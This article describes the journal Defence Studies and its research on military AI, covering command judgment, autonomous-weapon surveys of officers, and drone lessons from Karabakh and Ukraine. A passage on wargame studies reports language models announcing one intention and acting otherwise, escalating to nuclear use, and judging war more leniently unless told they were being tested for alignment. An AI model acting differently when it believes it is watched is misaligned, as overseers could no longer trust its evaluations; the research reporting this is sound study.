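# Defence Studies: the journal and its research on military AI

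## What the journal is and how it publishes research on AI

*Defence Studies* is a peer-reviewed academic journal about defence policy and armed forces. It first appeared in spring 2001, and its publisher is now the British academic company Taylor & Francis. Its articles cover alliances, strategy, defence industries and how armed forces organise themselves. Some recent ones cover artificial intelligence (AI) and weapons that need little or no human control.

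### Founders, publishers and the link to King's

The founding editors were David Hall and Wyn Bowen, both of King's College London, according to the publisher's description in Defence Studies' *About this journal*. The library record for the Joint Services Command and Staff College's *Defence studies* (2001) calls it "The journal of the Joint Services Command and Staff College," which suggests that it belonged to the college rather than to King's. The college trains British officers from all three services and is part of the UK Defence Academy. King's has a teaching partnership with the academy, which its Defence Studies Department describes in King's College London's *About Defence Studies*, and this may explain why King's scholars edited the college's journal.

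Frank Cass & Co., a London firm with a long list in politics, history and military science, first published the journal, with three issues a year. The first issue included Michael Howard on grand strategy in the twentieth century and Lawrence Freedman on grand strategy in the twenty-first. Taylor & Francis bought the firm two years later, as Acreman (2003) told customers on 28 July 2003 in *Taylor & Francis announce acquisition of Frank Cass & Co*. The purchase included *Defence Studies* and more than 60 other Cass journals. Taylor & Francis merged with the Informa group in 2004, which is why the articles now carry the name Informa UK Limited.

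The most recent editor on record is Simon J. Smith, of the Center for War and Society at San Diego State University. The publisher's page listing him is undated but gives citation figures for 2023, so it is probably no older than 2024. A College of Europe profile, *Simon J. Smith*, lists him as editor-in-chief while he was at Staffordshire University, so the post seems to have moved with him rather than being tied to one university.

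The journal has little connection left to King's. Only one of the twenty editorial board members, Andrew Dorman, gives King's as his affiliation. There is no sign of a formal tie to the Defence Studies Department. The publisher's page lists no sponsoring college or university, and the department does not mention the journal when describing its own work.

Two other publications have names confusingly similar to that of *Defence Studies* but are separate from it. One is King's College London's *Defence-in-Depth*, where the department presents its own series of short research features, some of them about AI. MacCrimmon wrote *UK Defence's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Landscape*, the first of three blog posts, as a Royal Marines officer on a staff course. Another contributor, an engineer studying for a master's degree at King's, looked for lessons about adopting AI in the history of the warship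 HMS Warrior. The other publication is the *Journal of Defence Studies*, which the Indian institute IDSA publishes. In it, Augustine (2026) discusses India's defence reforms in *Reforms Without Legislation?*

### AI in the journal

The editors ask for theoretical or empirical work on "contemporary defence and emergent warfare" that is useful to professionals as well as scholars. Their scope statement lists force transformation, cyber defence, counter-insurgency, naval warfare and tactical nuclear strategy as subjects of recent articles. It does not mention AI, though it remarks generally that "techno-scientific" fields influence the character of war. The omission means little, because the list is short and the journal has published articles on AI.

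No title in the first issue of 2001 mentions AI or autonomy, and the closest piece to the subject of new weapons was an essay on American missile defence. ScienceGate's *Defence Studies*, an index of the journal's contents, lists ten items from around late 2021, including two about AI or autonomous weapons. Galliott and Wyatt (2021), in *A consideration of how emerging military leaders perceive themes*, surveyed Australian officer cadets about autonomous weapons. The other item is Lorenzo Cladi's three-page review of James Johnson's book on AI and the future of warfare. Half of the ten items are about "remote warfare", the practice of fighting at a distance through air power, local partners and small deployments.

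Johnson's own article, *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, followed in 2022 and argued that AI cannot take over a commander's judgement. The OODA loop is a model of decision-making in four steps: observe, orient, decide, act. AI was not prominent in early 2025, judging by the editors' posts on the Defence Studies account on the social network Bluesky. They announced a special issue on the defence industries of small and medium powers, a special section on NATO at 75, and single articles on cyber defence, space and remote work in the Finnish forces. None of the posts from January to June was about AI.

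Three articles came out in June 2026. *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* (Sari and Evans, 2026) examines what the British Ministry of Defence and the companies that develop military AI should each do to keep it within the rules of war. *The future of military doctrine* covers the 2020 Karabakh war between Armenia and Azerbaijan, and *Innovating at the pace of relevance* covers Ukraine's unmanned systems. The three are among the journal's six latest papers listed in Researcher.Life's *Defence Studies Journal Specifications*.

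These few examples suggest growth, but they are not a full count. Counting titles that mention AI would also be unreliable, because it would leave out the article on Ukraine, whose title refers only to "unmanned systems", and include Cladi's piece, which is a book review.

The following sections cover the five research articles from 2021, 2022 and 2026 because they differ in method. One is an argument from military theory, one is a report of a survey, two are studies of particular wars and one is an interpretation of law. They are not a representative sample of the journal, and they express only their authors' views. Taylor & Francis states that it does not endorse the views in what it publishes, and neither the staff college nor King's has endorsed these articles.

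### Review, access and citations

A manuscript sent to Defence Studies goes first to the editors, who can reject it immediately. If they find it suitable, it normally goes to two referees. The review is double-anonymised, so the author and the referees do not know each other's identities. Articles in a special issue go through a similar process, and at least one expert also reads the whole issue. The editorial team checks book reviews itself, without outside referees, so Cladi's review of a book on AI was not refereed as the five research articles were.

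The referees are experts in defence and war studies who come from universities, think tanks and non-governmental organisations, and occasionally from armed or police forces. They are well placed to judge an argument about command or an interpretation of a recent war. But the review policy does not require a referee from computer science, so claims in the AI articles about what machine learning can or cannot do may well have been published without a specialist checking them. This is a reason to check the technical claims separately, even when the rest of the argument is sound.

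The journal accepts 39% of submissions. The publisher gives no year for that figure and does not say whether it includes papers that editors reject without review.

Defence Studies is a hybrid journal, which means that libraries subscribe to it but authors can make individual articles free to everyone, usually for a fee that a university or research funder may cover. Sari and Evans made their article free in this way.

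The citation measures on the publisher's page are all for 2023:

| Measure | 2023 value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| CiteScore | 2.3 | Average citations per document, counted over four years |
| SNIP | 0.984 | Citations adjusted for how much scholars in the field cite; 1 is about average |
| SJR | 0.349 | Citations weighted by the standing of the journals they come from |

The publisher also puts the journal in the top quarter for CiteScore, but a journal can appear in several subject lists, and the publisher quotes the one where it ranks highest. Researcher.Life lists lower values, a CiteScore of 2 and a SNIP of 0.61, but gives no year, so comparing them with the publisher's doesn't show whether the journal has risen or fallen. All of these numbers are averages across the journal's articles, so they can't show whether a particular article on AI is right.

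### From submission to publication

On average, authors wait 74 days for a first decision and 156 days for a first decision after review. The first average is presumably so much shorter because it takes in the papers that editors reject on sight. Once the editors accept an article, it is online in about two weeks. These are averages for the whole journal, again without a year. Three of the AI articles print their own dates:

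| Article | Received | Accepted | Online | Days from receipt to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galliott and Wyatt | 5 November 2020 | 27 November 2021 | 9 December 2021 | 399 |
| Johnson | 6 May 2022 | 13 July 2022 | 22 July 2022 | 77 |
| Sari and Evans | 24 December 2025 | 5 June 2026 | 10 June 2026 | 168 |

Nearly all of the waiting comes before acceptance. Galliott and Wyatt waited more than five times as long as Johnson, whose paper was accepted after 68 days, less than half the average time to a first decision after review. The dates alone are not enough to tell whether the referees were quick or asked for few changes.

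Johnson's article went online in July 2022, but the citation in the University of Aberdeen's archive gives volume 23, number 1, which is the volume for 2023, so a reader who goes by the issue would date the article a year too late.

A year's delay can matter far more for a claim about AI than for a history of the Victorian army, because the technology may have changed before anyone reads the claim. Johnson's article came out four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its remarks on the limits of machine learning are about the systems of early 2022 at the latest. A reader today has to ask which of those remarks apply only to those systems and which would hold for any machine.

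Time in review is only part of the lag, and sometimes the smaller part. Authors can update a manuscript during review. Sari and Evans submitted theirs in December 2025, and the published version cites a 2026 source on the American use of Maven, an AI system, in operations in Iran. But they support their claim that AI has "traditionally struggled" with common sense with works from 2021 and 2022. That evidence was four or five years old at publication, and faster review would not have made it more recent. The study of the Karabakh war came out more than five years after the fighting ended.

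Age weakens some claims more than others. The duty to distinguish civilians from military targets has not changed since 2020, but a claim that no machine can do a certain task needs to be checked against current systems each time someone relies on it.

### Terms

Five terms recur in the articles, and writers on defence do not always use them in the same way. The meanings below hold throughout.

An *AI decision-support system* is software that analyses data and gives people recommendations, such as possible targets, without itself applying force. Sari and Evans consider a hypothetical system that takes in battlefield data and recommends decisions to a commander. They conclude that it is not a weapon because it is not designed to inflict physical harm directly. Their argument depends on a person making a real decision after the recommendation. If the software picked targets and other forces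 struck them with no decision in between, they write, the decision to attack would itself be automated.

An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Autonomy comes in degrees, and Galliott and Wyatt put four hypothetical robots to their cadets to capture this:

- A: a human operator controls every function.
- B: humans are in control, but the robot performs some preprogrammed functions independently.
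- C: the robot follows preprogrammed rules to decide how to use force within a set area, with no need for direct human oversight.
- D: the robot imitates human decision-making, sets its own tasks in any environment and learns from its mistakes.

This definition covers C and D. It excludes remotely piloted drones, however advanced, and this distinction will matter for the two wars.

Galliott and Wyatt quote another definition, from a campaigner against "killer robots", that is based on the absence of "meaningful human control". Wyatt's own earlier definition of a *fully* autonomous weapon requires that the machine decide whether to fire "without human supervision or guidance". A weapon that chooses its own targets while an officer watches, ready to switch it off, is an autonomous weapon system in the sense used here. It would not meet Wyatt's definition of a fully autonomous one, and people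 could disagree about whether the officer's control is meaningful. In *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, Wyatt calls the problem of definition one of the major obstacles to an international response, whether states want to regulate such weapons or ban their development.

*Command and control*, often shortened to C2, means commanders' authority over their forces, together with the people and systems through which they exercise that authority. Johnson defines it more narrowly as "the authority and direction assigned to a commander". The wider sense is more useful here because AI enters command through the staff and systems. Software can take over much of the work that used to inform a commander's decisions without changing the commander's legal authority.

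*Doctrine* is the set of principles that an armed force teaches and follows in planning and fighting. It includes rules for using equipment, such as the rule that tanks should advance with infantry and under the cover of air defence. An army can lose tanks because it ignored this rule or because the rule was out of date.

*Military innovation* is a significant change in how an armed force fights or organises itself. An army that buys a thousand drones innovates in this sense if it builds new units around them, retrains its officers and changes how it finds and strikes targets, but not if it gives them to existing units that fight as before. Scholars define the term in many ways, and some would include smaller changes.

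## Can AI take over a commander's judgment?

In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, Johnson argues that AI cannot take over a commander's judgment. He thinks that it cannot reliably help commanders to understand a strategic situation, let alone understand it for them, and that its spread makes human commanders more important at every level. His argument is conceptual, and he ran no experiment and tested no system. He draws on military theory, psychology and the study of complex systems to build what he calls a "theory-driven hypothesis", which others could check against data, some of which now exists.

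### Boyd's loop

John Boyd, an American fighter pilot turned theorist, described fighting as a repeated cycle. A pilot observes an enemy aircraft, orients (works out what the observation means), decides on a manoeuvre and acts, and the result gives him something new to observe. The usual lesson from this simple version is that whoever completes the cycle faster wins, because the opponent is always reacting to a situation that has already changed.

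Boyd's fuller version, which Johnson calls the "real" loop, comes from a 1995 presentation. In it, orientation includes cultural traditions, past experience, new information and the effort to make sense of them. It affects what people notice as well as what they do about it. Suppose two commanders watch trucks leave a barracks. One has lived through a surprise attack and thinks the trucks are an invasion force, while the other has watched the same exercise every spring and thinks this is another. Each then looks for different evidence, and going round the loop faster doesn't help the one who is wrong.

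Johnson cites James Hasik and Jim Storr, who object that the loop has little to offer beyond air combat, for instance in an insurgency or a nuclear crisis. Others call it pseudoscience or complain that no evidence could prove it false. Johnson sides with Frans Osinga, a Dutch officer and scholar of Boyd, who replies that the critics misunderstand what the loop is for. On this reading, Boyd meant the loop as an analogy for how commanders and their organisations adapt, not as a tested model of war.

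That is a fair defence of Boyd, but it weakens Johnson's argument. An analogy can remind people that interpretation matters, but Johnson needs other premises to show that a machine is unable to interpret.

### The argument

He first argues that commanders must answer questions that information alone does not settle, such as which interests are worth soldiers' lives, or when a state should sue for peace instead of escalating. To do so, they need the context that Boyd called orientation.

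Machine learning, Johnson continues, works by induction, finding patterns in past data and using them to fill in what is missing. This suits logistics or satellite navigation, where conditions are fairly stable. It works badly where data is scarce or an enemy has tampered with it. Nuclear war is the extreme case, because no two nuclear-armed states have ever fought one, so a system would have to learn from simulations. People facing something new can reason by abduction, which means inferring the best explanation for a puzzling fact.

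Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, base their whole argument on this difference and conclude that neither more data nor more computing power will remove it. Johnson is more careful: in a note, he limits his claims to "narrow", task-specific AI, such as facial recognition and Siri, and accepts that a general AI could complete the entire loop without people.

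War is also non-linear, meaning that effects are out of proportion to their causes, partly because the enemy reacts. Once an army learns how the other side's software picks targets, it builds decoys, and the software's training data no longer matches how that army behaves. Johnson infers that machines in war "cannot predict outcomes and thus control" them. But people cannot reliably predict a reacting enemy either. Johnson grants that their decisions are "far from perfect" and says only that experience, culture and emotion give them "a sporting chance". He has no data on either people or machines to support the comparison.

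Johnson's remaining premise comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied accidents. A system is complex if its parts interact in ways that nobody planned, and tightly coupled if each step follows so quickly from the last that nobody has time to intervene. A university is loosely coupled, so its staff can usually repair a mistake. Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled have accidents that nobody can foresee, and Johnson expects linked military algorithms to be both. He mentions a Patriot air defence system that misidentified an American F-18 in 2003. The Patriot's operators did not correct the error, and the pilot died.

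However, Perrow's theory supports Johnson's warning better than it supports his remedy. Johnson wants officers on the spot to keep the freedom to decide. By his own account, Perrow thought that giving battlefield commanders more freedom would not prevent accidents in such systems, because they cannot foresee the failures either.

### Why limiting AI to tactics would not contain it

An obvious compromise is to let AI handle small tactical decisions and leave strategy to people. This relies on distinguishing prediction from judgment. Prediction means estimating missing information, such as how likely it is that a vehicle is a radar and that a strike would destroy it. Judgment means deciding what to do, given what the commander wants and is willing to risk.

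Johnson expects the line between them to blur. People who are tired and short of time tend to defer to machines, a habit known as automation bias. The software also influences the decision beforehand by selecting what the commander sees, a point Johnson takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

An invented case shows how a sound recommendation can go wrong. Two nuclear-armed neighbours are fighting a limited war over a border valley. One side's battalion is under shellfire, and its AI decision-support system finds the radar directing the guns and recommends a missile strike. The radar is a lawful target, no civilians are nearby and the missile will destroy it. A captain approves the strike within a minute and the shelling stops. But the radar was also part of the enemy's early-warning network. Officers in the enemy capital see a gap in their coverage, suspect a nuclear first strike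 is coming and disperse their missile launchers. The strike has caused a nuclear crisis, although the captain's government wanted to confine the war to the valley.

A human staff officer could have recommended the same strike, but software changes the speed and number of such decisions. If the staff had needed an hour to find the radar, someone at headquarters might have asked what else it was for. A better algorithm working on the same narrow problem would only have found the radar sooner. So Johnson's conclusion that limiting AI to tactics will not contain its strategic effects does not depend on AI performing poorly, and can hold even if he is wrong about machine learning.

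Armies have a partial safeguard in mission command, under which senior commanders set the aim and subordinates choose how to achieve it. A captain who understood that the aim was to keep the war small might have checked before firing. Johnson fears that AI will weaken the roles of both senior commanders and subordinates in this arrangement.

A "strategic corporal" is a junior leader whose local decisions have strategic consequences. The term comes from Charles Krulak, a US Marine general whom Johnson mistakenly places in the Army. With AI, such leaders must also judge in real time whether an algorithm is reliable, and Johnson doubts that training can prepare them for the whole burden. A "tactical general" is a senior commander who receives live information from the battlefield and starts directing small units from far away. Junior officers then get less practice at making decisions, which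 becomes a problem if an enemy jams the link. Johnson does not measure how common either problem is or settle how the two would interact.

### Testing the claims about capability

Some of Johnson's claims are about what AI could do in 2022, and new evidence can overturn these directly. Others are about who should hold authority and take responsibility.

The clearest challenge comes from DASH 3, an American experiment held in Las Vegas in September 2025. Software teams and military operators from the United States, Canada and Britain drew up plans for the same simulated problems. According to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human plans. The AI tools took less than a minute, while people took about 19 minutes.

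The tasks included protecting a drifting Navy ship, and many were outside the operators' normal training. Johnson expected people to do better than machines in unfamiliar situations, but here they did worse. However, the officer in charge explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) that the comparison favoured the software. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, and the company behind the best tool had cleaned and reformatted the data for it. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and generating plans is one of 13 steps in producing a plan that can be executed. The Air Force also scored the plans as proposals, and proposing a plan is easier than carrying it out against an enemy who responds.

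So it is no longer true that AI fails at planning whenever the situation is new, at least when people supply the relevant facts. Even Hochfellner (2026), who warns against uncritical reliance on AI, accepts in *Operational Art In The Digital Age* that it can increasingly emulate parts of operational planning. Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force Experiments With AI Boosts Battle Management Speed Accuracy* that machines in the previous experiment produced 30 times more options than human-only teams. This result fits Johnson's view better, because somebody has to choose among those options.

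Facing an opponent who reacts is a harder test. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play rival national leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced.

| Model | Wins against other models, no deadline | Wins against other models, with deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
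|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

In the open-ended games, Claude's forecasts missed by an average of 85 points on an escalation scale that runs up to 1,000. This is evidence against the claim that machines cannot predict a reacting enemy. The results were different in games with deadlines. In one, Claude was ahead with one turn left and forecast that GPT-5.2 would make a nuclear demonstration (250 points), but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear strike (850 points) and won. A staff that had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have thought it cautious. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario.

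Johnson also wrote that people, "unlike machines", can examine their own thinking. Payne's models did produce such self-assessments, some of them accurate, but these often did not change the models' decisions. In one game, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, but escalated sharply on the same turn.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model ever chose a concession. Full nuclear war happened only three times, and in two of those a rule that simulated accidents had raised GPT-5.2's choice to the maximum. There were no human players, and the game had artificial victory conditions, so the 95% is a poor guide to what AI would advise in a real crisis. Payne does cite a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which the models of the time were more aggressive than the national security experts who took part.

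Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, got a very different figure. They put single multiple-choice questions to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time. The two results are compatible, because a long game gives a model many chances to use nuclear weapons and an opponent who pushes it to do so.

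Inconsistency was the bigger problem. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The study has no human answers for comparison, and experts might disagree with one another just as much. But a commander who gets a nuclear threat from one run and restraint from the next learns little about what to do.

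A model's judgment can also depend on how the question is worded. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average fell from 20.7 to 7.3 when the prompt began with a sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values. The probability of success had the most influence on 17 of the models without that sentence, while civilian casualties had the most influence on 12 of them with it. An officer who delegates a judgment to such a model may unintentionally set its priorities by how they phrase the question.

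All of this evidence comes from simulations, which leave out much of what Johnson worries about. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) quotes Eliahu Niewood, a senior US Air Force official, as saying in November 2026 that the fog of war is "not something we really know how to incorporate" into wargames. Nor do any of these studies test Perrow's premise, which would take many linked systems running at once, so it remains plausible but unproven. The evidence counts most against the premise about machine learning, leaving only a narrower worry about reliability. A model may plan and forecast well, then give a different answer when the deadline or the wording changes.

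### Authority and responsibility

Better software would not settle who may order an attack. Johnson tends to merge this question with the question of whether machines are able to command, as when he writes that they cannot provide ethical leadership. A model might write an excellent moral argument for holding fire and still have no authority to give the order, and nobody can court-martial a model if the order turns out to be a crime. This part of his case does not depend on the state of AI in 2022. The commander's legal duties are a separate matter.

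The practical danger is that a person keeps the authority to decide but stops using it. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, because AI shortens the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Johnson predicted something close to this in 2022.

His later work focuses on this danger. In *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?*, Johnson (2026) argues that decision-support systems can erode people's moral agency, their capacity to make moral choices and answer for them. He attributes this to automation bias, over-reliance and the habit of treating software like a person. He proposes basing the systems' design on a mix of ethical traditions that emphasise good character, firm rules and consequences. He also wants mandatory override mechanisms,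 ways to keep users from trusting the systems too much or too little, and context-specific training.

In 2022 he doubted that AI could reliably complement commanders at all, but his emphasis has since shifted to how to build AI that supports them. The new position is easier to defend, but an override helps only an officer who has time to use it and some reason to doubt the recommendation. The captain in the radar example could have refused the strike, but he saw nothing on the screen to suggest that he should.

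## Autonomous weapons and drones: a survey of cadets and lessons from two wars

Johnson argued from theory about what commanders should keep for themselves, while Galliott and Wyatt surveyed people training to become commanders. In *A consideration of how emerging military leaders perceive themes*, they use the results to examine the debate on autonomous weapons from the point of view of the officers who may have to oversee them. They conclude that, as long as no treaty bans such weapons in advance, policymakers should check their assumptions with junior officers. The Australian Department of Defence funded the research.

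### What the cadets answered

The percentages below come from an earlier article, Galliott and Wyatt (2020), in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. It reports an early 2019 survey of more than 800 officer cadets and midshipmen at the Australian Defence Force Academy, which trains future officers of all three services. The *Defence Studies* article describes the same four robots in almost the same words, so it very probably uses the same survey, but the figures should be cited only as findings of the 2020 article.

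Almost all the respondents were between 18 and 24, and about a quarter were women. 45% of the respondents came from the Army, 33% from the Air Force and 22% from the Navy.

Galliott and Wyatt asked cadets how willing they would be to deploy in a team "involving robots to achieve a combat mission". The counts in the article imply that about 94% were willing or somewhat willing to deploy with robot A, which a person controls completely, and about 87% with robot B, which performs some preprogrammed functions by itself. The share fell to 51.7% for robot C, which decides how to use force within a set area, and the number who were unsure rose sharply.

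Robot D sets its own tasks in any environment. In the authors' own breakdown, 41.9% of the Navy respondents, 48.2% of the Army and 50% of the Air Force were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with it, which comes to about 47% of the whole sample. The authors write that a majority would not deploy with it, and their conclusion calls this a "significant majority", but that would be true only if it included people who were unsure.

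A few answers suggest that the word "robot" put some respondents off. Twenty-seven were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy even with robot A, although the Australian forces already use remotely controlled gun turrets that fit its description. The authors doubt that these cadets would refuse to serve in a unit with such a turret.

The cadets also rated ten possible benefits and thirteen possible risks. Between 83% and 89% thought it important that autonomous systems might reduce harm to Australian forces, allies and civilians. Fewer than 12% thought it important to reduce harm to enemy combatants, which the authors regard as a warning sign and a reason for more ethics training. Only 26.5% thought lower costs were important, though defence planners often use cost to justify buying these systems.

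Among the risks, cadets most often rated accuracy (over 86%) and safety (83%) as important. More cadets considered loss of human control important (75.5%) than accountability (59.4%), though another 29.1% called accountability somewhat important.

In the survey reported in the *Defence Studies* article, cadets ranked who should be held responsible if robot C makes an error while operating in its set area and according to the manufacturer's instructions. The ranks ran from "most responsible" (1) to "somewhat responsible" (7). The scale had no option for "not responsible at all", so the rankings can show whom the cadets would blame first, but not whether they thought everyone on the list deserved some blame.

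### What trainees' attitudes can show

The survey is good evidence of what these cadets thought in 2019 and of which arguments were likely to persuade them. It is much weaker evidence of how they would behave. A lieutenant does not normally choose the unit's equipment. A cadet who ticks "unwilling" may well deploy when ordered to, and another may tick "willing" but switch the machine off after its first mistake. Most of the respondents had no experience of command, and none had used robot D, which was hypothetical.

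Galliott and Wyatt expect that if a platoon commander distrusts a machine, the soldiers will too, and the unit will leave it behind even if doctrine requires its use. This is plausible, but the survey covers only the first step, the attitudes of future officers. Galliott and Wyatt recommend training to make officers more comfortable with autonomous systems. Whether that is desirable depends on the system, because officers are right to distrust an inaccurate weapon.

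The survey results also don't establish that cadets are more favourable to autonomous weapons than civilians are. In a 2019 poll for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 59% of 1,000 Australians opposed such weapons. But that poll measured approval, while Galliott and Wyatt asked cadets about serving alongside a robot, and someone can disapprove of a weapon and still be willing to deploy with it.

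The cadets also had to judge each robot as a whole. Robot D combines several features, so the answers don't show which ones the cadets objected to.

### More senior officers in the United States and Finland

For an experiment reported in *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were between 36 and 55, and future generals and admirals come from this group. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology that the US Army uses in a large war, and rated their trust in it. Lushenko randomly and independently varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, the civilian deaths it caused and the rules governing it. This let him estimate how much each one affected trust.

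On a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. The officers also trusted manually operated systems less than shared control, so more human control didn't always mean more trust. The highest level of precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with the lowest. Civilian deaths had a much larger effect. The highest number lowered trust by 0.31 compared with a system that killed at most two civilians. Whether the technology was on the ground, in the air or in space made no clear difference.

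That ordering may not hold in practice, because Lushenko told the officers how many civilians had died, whereas a real commander has to decide whether to trust a system before knowing what it will do. Autonomy might matter more when the outcome is uncertain, because human control is then the main protection against a bad one.

Lushenko also presents his results as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, such as whether to go to war, but his scenario describes the Army using a new technology against an equal opponent, not making a decision of that kind. The technology's possible purposes include strikes, intelligence collection and relaying communications. He argues that officers' attitudes probably carry over from one level of war to another, and invites researchers who disagree to repeat the experiment with explicitly strategic scenarios. Until someone does, the results are better evidence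 about trust in weapons and equipment than about trust in an AI adviser.

For *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, Turunen and Keinonen (2026) surveyed Finnish officers on the general staff course between 2023 and 2025. The 134 who responded, 69% of those invited, had roughly ten to fifteen years of service. One survey statement was that advanced AI could independently manage precisely defined and limited operations, "including giving orders to soldiers". The officers had to assume that the law allowed this and that other NATO members had approved something similar.

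The officers strongly supported using AI for demanding military tasks as long as a person remained "on the loop", supervising the system and able to intervene. Many opposed letting AI make decisions about lethal force. Some suggested that AI might give orders to autonomous systems but not to people. The assumption about legality makes these objections more significant, since they could not rest merely on a belief that the practice was unlawful.

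Opinion among the Finnish students seems to have shifted. By autumn 2025, most respondents favoured using AI as widely as possible and argued that limiting it to routine data collection would give an adversary the advantage. But Turunen and Keinonen surveyed different classes of students, so they can't show that any individual officer changed their mind. Lushenko found that trust did not depend on whether China or Russia also had the technology. The two findings are compatible because fear of an adversary can give people a reason to use AI without giving them a reason to think it works.

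### Karabakh: which machines, and how much did they matter?

*The future of military doctrine*, subtitled "lessons on AI and autonomy from the 2020 Karabakh War", appeared in *Defence Studies* on 19 June 2026. Researcher.Life lists only the paper's title and date, not its findings. Any lesson about AI from that war depends on how much of the targeting machines did and whether drones explain the war's outcome.

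In autumn 2020 Azerbaijan attacked the Armenian forces holding Nagorno-Karabakh and nearby territory, and won in 44 days. Its best-known drone was the Turkish Bayraktar TB2. A crew on the ground flies the TB2, watches its video and decides when to fire, so any success the TB2 had is evidence about remotely piloted aircraft, not about AI choosing targets.

The Israeli Harop is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it has a target, then dives into the target and explodes. An operator can guide it by camera, or it can home in on radar signals by itself. When it guides itself it is an autonomous weapon system, but following a radar signal is a fixed rule and doesn't require machine learning, which is what most people now mean by AI. *The Democratisation of Precision Strike in the Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a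 Harop's part in a successful strike on an Armenian S-300 air defence site. The strike's success alone doesn't show whether a person or the weapon picked the target.

Commentators at the time didn't treat the drones as fully autonomous either. *The military is calling in AI for support*, a November 2020 article on the website of the Georgetown University research centre CSET, described full autonomy as an even bigger change that might come later.

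There is more disagreement about how much the drones affected the result. An account in European Security & Defence (2021) called the war the first modern one decided mainly by unmanned weapons. Kofman (2020), an analyst of the Russian armed forces, called the drones a "tactical sensation" but thought they marked "an evolution more so than a revolution" in airpower. In his view, the war confirmed what armies had long known, that aircraft can devastate a large ground force with poor air defences.

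The two accounts are closer than they seem. Even in the European Security & Defence account, Azerbaijan's victory was unsurprising, because Armenia was outnumbered and outspent, Turkey backed Azerbaijan, and Russia stayed out. If Azerbaijan was likely to win anyway, drones explain how and how quickly it won better than they explain why it won.

Other writers suggest further causes. ECFR's *Military lessons from Nagorno-Karabakh* (2020) attributes much of the result to money and to Turkish and Israeli technology that was better than Armenia's. The Atlas Institute (2026) blames the doctrine Armenia inherited from the Soviet Union, with its micromanagement and insistence on holding positions. It also notes that Armenia has about a third of Azerbaijan's population and could not replace its losses. Cheterian (2024), in *Technological determinism or strategic advantage*, compares the war with the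 first Karabakh war, which the Armenian side won in the 1990s. The comparison is useful because it draws attention to factors other than weapons, but it can't isolate the effect of drones because Azerbaijan's wealth and army also changed between the wars.

In *The Second Nagorno-Karabakh War*, Rubin (2020), the first head of Israel's missile defence organisation, suggests that the causes may have worked together, with electronic warfare as the key. In his account, jamming blinded the Armenian radars, which made it easier to destroy the air defence batteries, and the drones could then attack. He admitted that it was not yet clear how Azerbaijan had done it. If he is right, an army that bought the same drones without the jamming would do much worse.

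This matters more for doctrine than whether to call it a revolution. If Armenia lost its tanks because they had no protection from air attack, the rule that armour needs air defence still holds. Showing that the rule is out of date would require a case where drones defeated modern, working air defences, but the usual accounts of Karabakh describe old or blinded ones.

New developments included effective airpower that a state could buy without building a large air force, and strike footage that Azerbaijan's defence ministry published as propaganda. The footage is poor evidence of how well the drones worked, because the ministry had no reason to publish misses.

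### Ukraine: innovation from below, and from above

*Innovating at the pace of relevance*, the article on Ukraine's unmanned systems, followed on 25 June 2026. Researcher.Life again lists only a title and a date, so the article's causal argument is unclear. Other researchers who have studied the subject disagree about how much credit soldiers at the front deserve.

The usual explanation is "user innovation", in which users change a product themselves instead of waiting for the manufacturer. Berthelsen and Hartmann's *User Innovation in Military Drone Development* (2026) applies the idea to the war from 2022 to 2025. In a typical case, soldiers adapt a commercial quadcopter, fly it in combat, see what fails and change it again. CEPA's *What Makes Ukrainian Defense Technology So Effective* describes a continuous loop of this kind, and Schwennesen, Hardy and Remler (2026) observe that Ukraine's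 operators and engineers are increasingly the same people. An engineer who is also an operator can learn about a problem without anyone having to write a report.

CSIS's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials, entrepreneurs and officers, and recommends "radical decentralization" and innovation from below. The interviewees know the system well, but many of them helped to build it or sell its products. The study also acknowledges that the old state defence sector, despite its faults, was indispensable to Ukraine's survival.

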